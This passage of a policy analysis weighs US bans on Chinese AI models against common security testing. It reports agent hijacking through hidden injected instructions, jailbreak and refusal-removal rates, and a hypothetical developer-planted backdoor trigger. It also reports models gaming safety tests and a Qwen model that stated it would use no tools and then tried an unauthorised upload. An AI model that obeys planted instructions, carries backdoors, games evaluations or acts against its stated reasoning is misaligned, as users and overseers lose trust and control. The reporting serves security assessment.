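One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to give an AI agent hidden instructions. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents using American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

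CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But private researchers later found similar weaknesses. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that low-skill attackers could get past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. One public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

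A newer Chinese model did much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on the model, whose developer is also known as Zhipu. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and selected the strongest attack for each of four malicious tasks. None of the attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also withstood more rounds of automatically generated attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than closed American ones.

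GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but when the purpose wasn't obviously malicious, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

An agency that wants an assistant to read its email should care more about whether the model can be hijacked than whether it refuses biology questions. On that measure, DeepSeek's 2025 models were a poor choice and GLM-5.2 looks reasonable. This difference shows that a Chinese developer's nationality is a crude guide to its model's defences. A Chinese state research institute also found differences among 15 Chinese models it tested in July 2025, rating nine as medium risk, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches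 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

### Weak defences and planted backdoors

The fifth finding in the chairs' report is that Chinese models pose growing risks and may differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Some of the evidence concerns misuse. The report estimates that someone spent $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. In tests by the security company Irregular, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). A ban on government use would not prevent such misuse, because criminals could still download the weights.

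A ban makes more sense as protection against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted by the developer. For example, a coding model could write secure code until a prompt mentioned a particular weapons system, then insert a flaw that only the developer knew how to exploit. Such a model might pass every test for jailbreaks and hijacking.

Testers would struggle to find the trigger by trying inputs. If it were a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. Chinese models have also become much better at recognising tests, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

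Cotton warned in his letter that backdoors "may be embedded" in Chinese models. The public evidence for this is weak. The chairs' report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Developers could have caused this deliberately, or it could be an accidental result of training the models to avoid those topics. Cotton's claim that Chinese models produce more vulnerable code "when the user is American" goes beyond this evidence.

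An incident with a Qwen model in October 2026 looked more suspicious. The AI company Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting threats. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it wouldn't use any tools, but then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection, and nobody has established that any data got out.

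The security company Check Point then replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the upload destinations varied. This is some evidence against a backdoor, since a spy would probably want the data to go to a particular place, but it can't rule one out. The attempted upload is a good reason to keep any such model away from an open internet connection.

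### Should every model take the same test?

Congress could instead require every model to pass the same security test, whatever country it came from. This would keep out an American model that followed hidden instructions, which none of the bans would do. If Congress extended the rules to private business, a test would also be fairer to companies such as Airbnb, because they could keep using a Chinese model that passed. The Pentagon could build on section 1533 of the 2026 NDAA, which calls for a department-wide framework for assessing models, including their security.

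Testing can reveal a model's weak defences but can't rule out a backdoor, so it is reasonable to ask who made the model and whether a hostile government could have forced them to tamper with it. China's intelligence law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work. An American developer could also have a spy on its staff or poisoned training data, but it would probably want to find and remove any backdoor.

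The best rule is probably to give all models the same test and ban models by origin only where a backdoor could do serious harm. A ban would make sense for writing missile system code, where a Chinese model could do serious damage even if it had passed every test, but not for sorting public comments on an isolated computer, where it can't do much damage.

### How could anyone enforce a ban?

Cotton's letter says that large defence contractors use Cursor to write software for the Pentagon. It isn't clear whether contractors that use Composer 2 break section 1532, because Moonshot developed the original model, but Anysphere, an American company, retrained it and sells it as Composer 2. If the ban covers only the original, a contractor can avoid it by buying a modified version, but if it also covers every model derived from the original, contractors must trace the history of each AI tool they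 use.

A ban on descendants makes more sense for security, because a hidden trigger can survive retraining, but it is harder to follow. Research by Cisco found that a country-of-origin label can hide which models a product was built from and what behaviour and security risks it inherited from them (Townsend, 2026, *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*).

Under the heading "Know What Is Running", the House chairs recommend a standard for recording a model's origins and an "AI bill of materials", so that buyers can see which models a product contains. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically.

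These records depend on suppliers being honest and well informed. An inspector with access to the weights can check some claims, because a model that has been renamed and lightly retrained still has most of its weights close to the original values. But many products run on the supplier's servers, so the buyer never has the weights. And if an American company trained a new model on a Chinese model's answers, the two would have no weights in common. Legislators would have to decide whether such a model counts as Chinese.

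The government could demand access to the model weights for its most sensitive systems and accept a signed declaration for the rest. A supplier that knowingly lied in that declaration to get paid could face a claim under the False Claims Act.

Contractors would also have less reason to hide a Chinese model if a good American one cost the same. The House chairs want a national effort to build American open-weight models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
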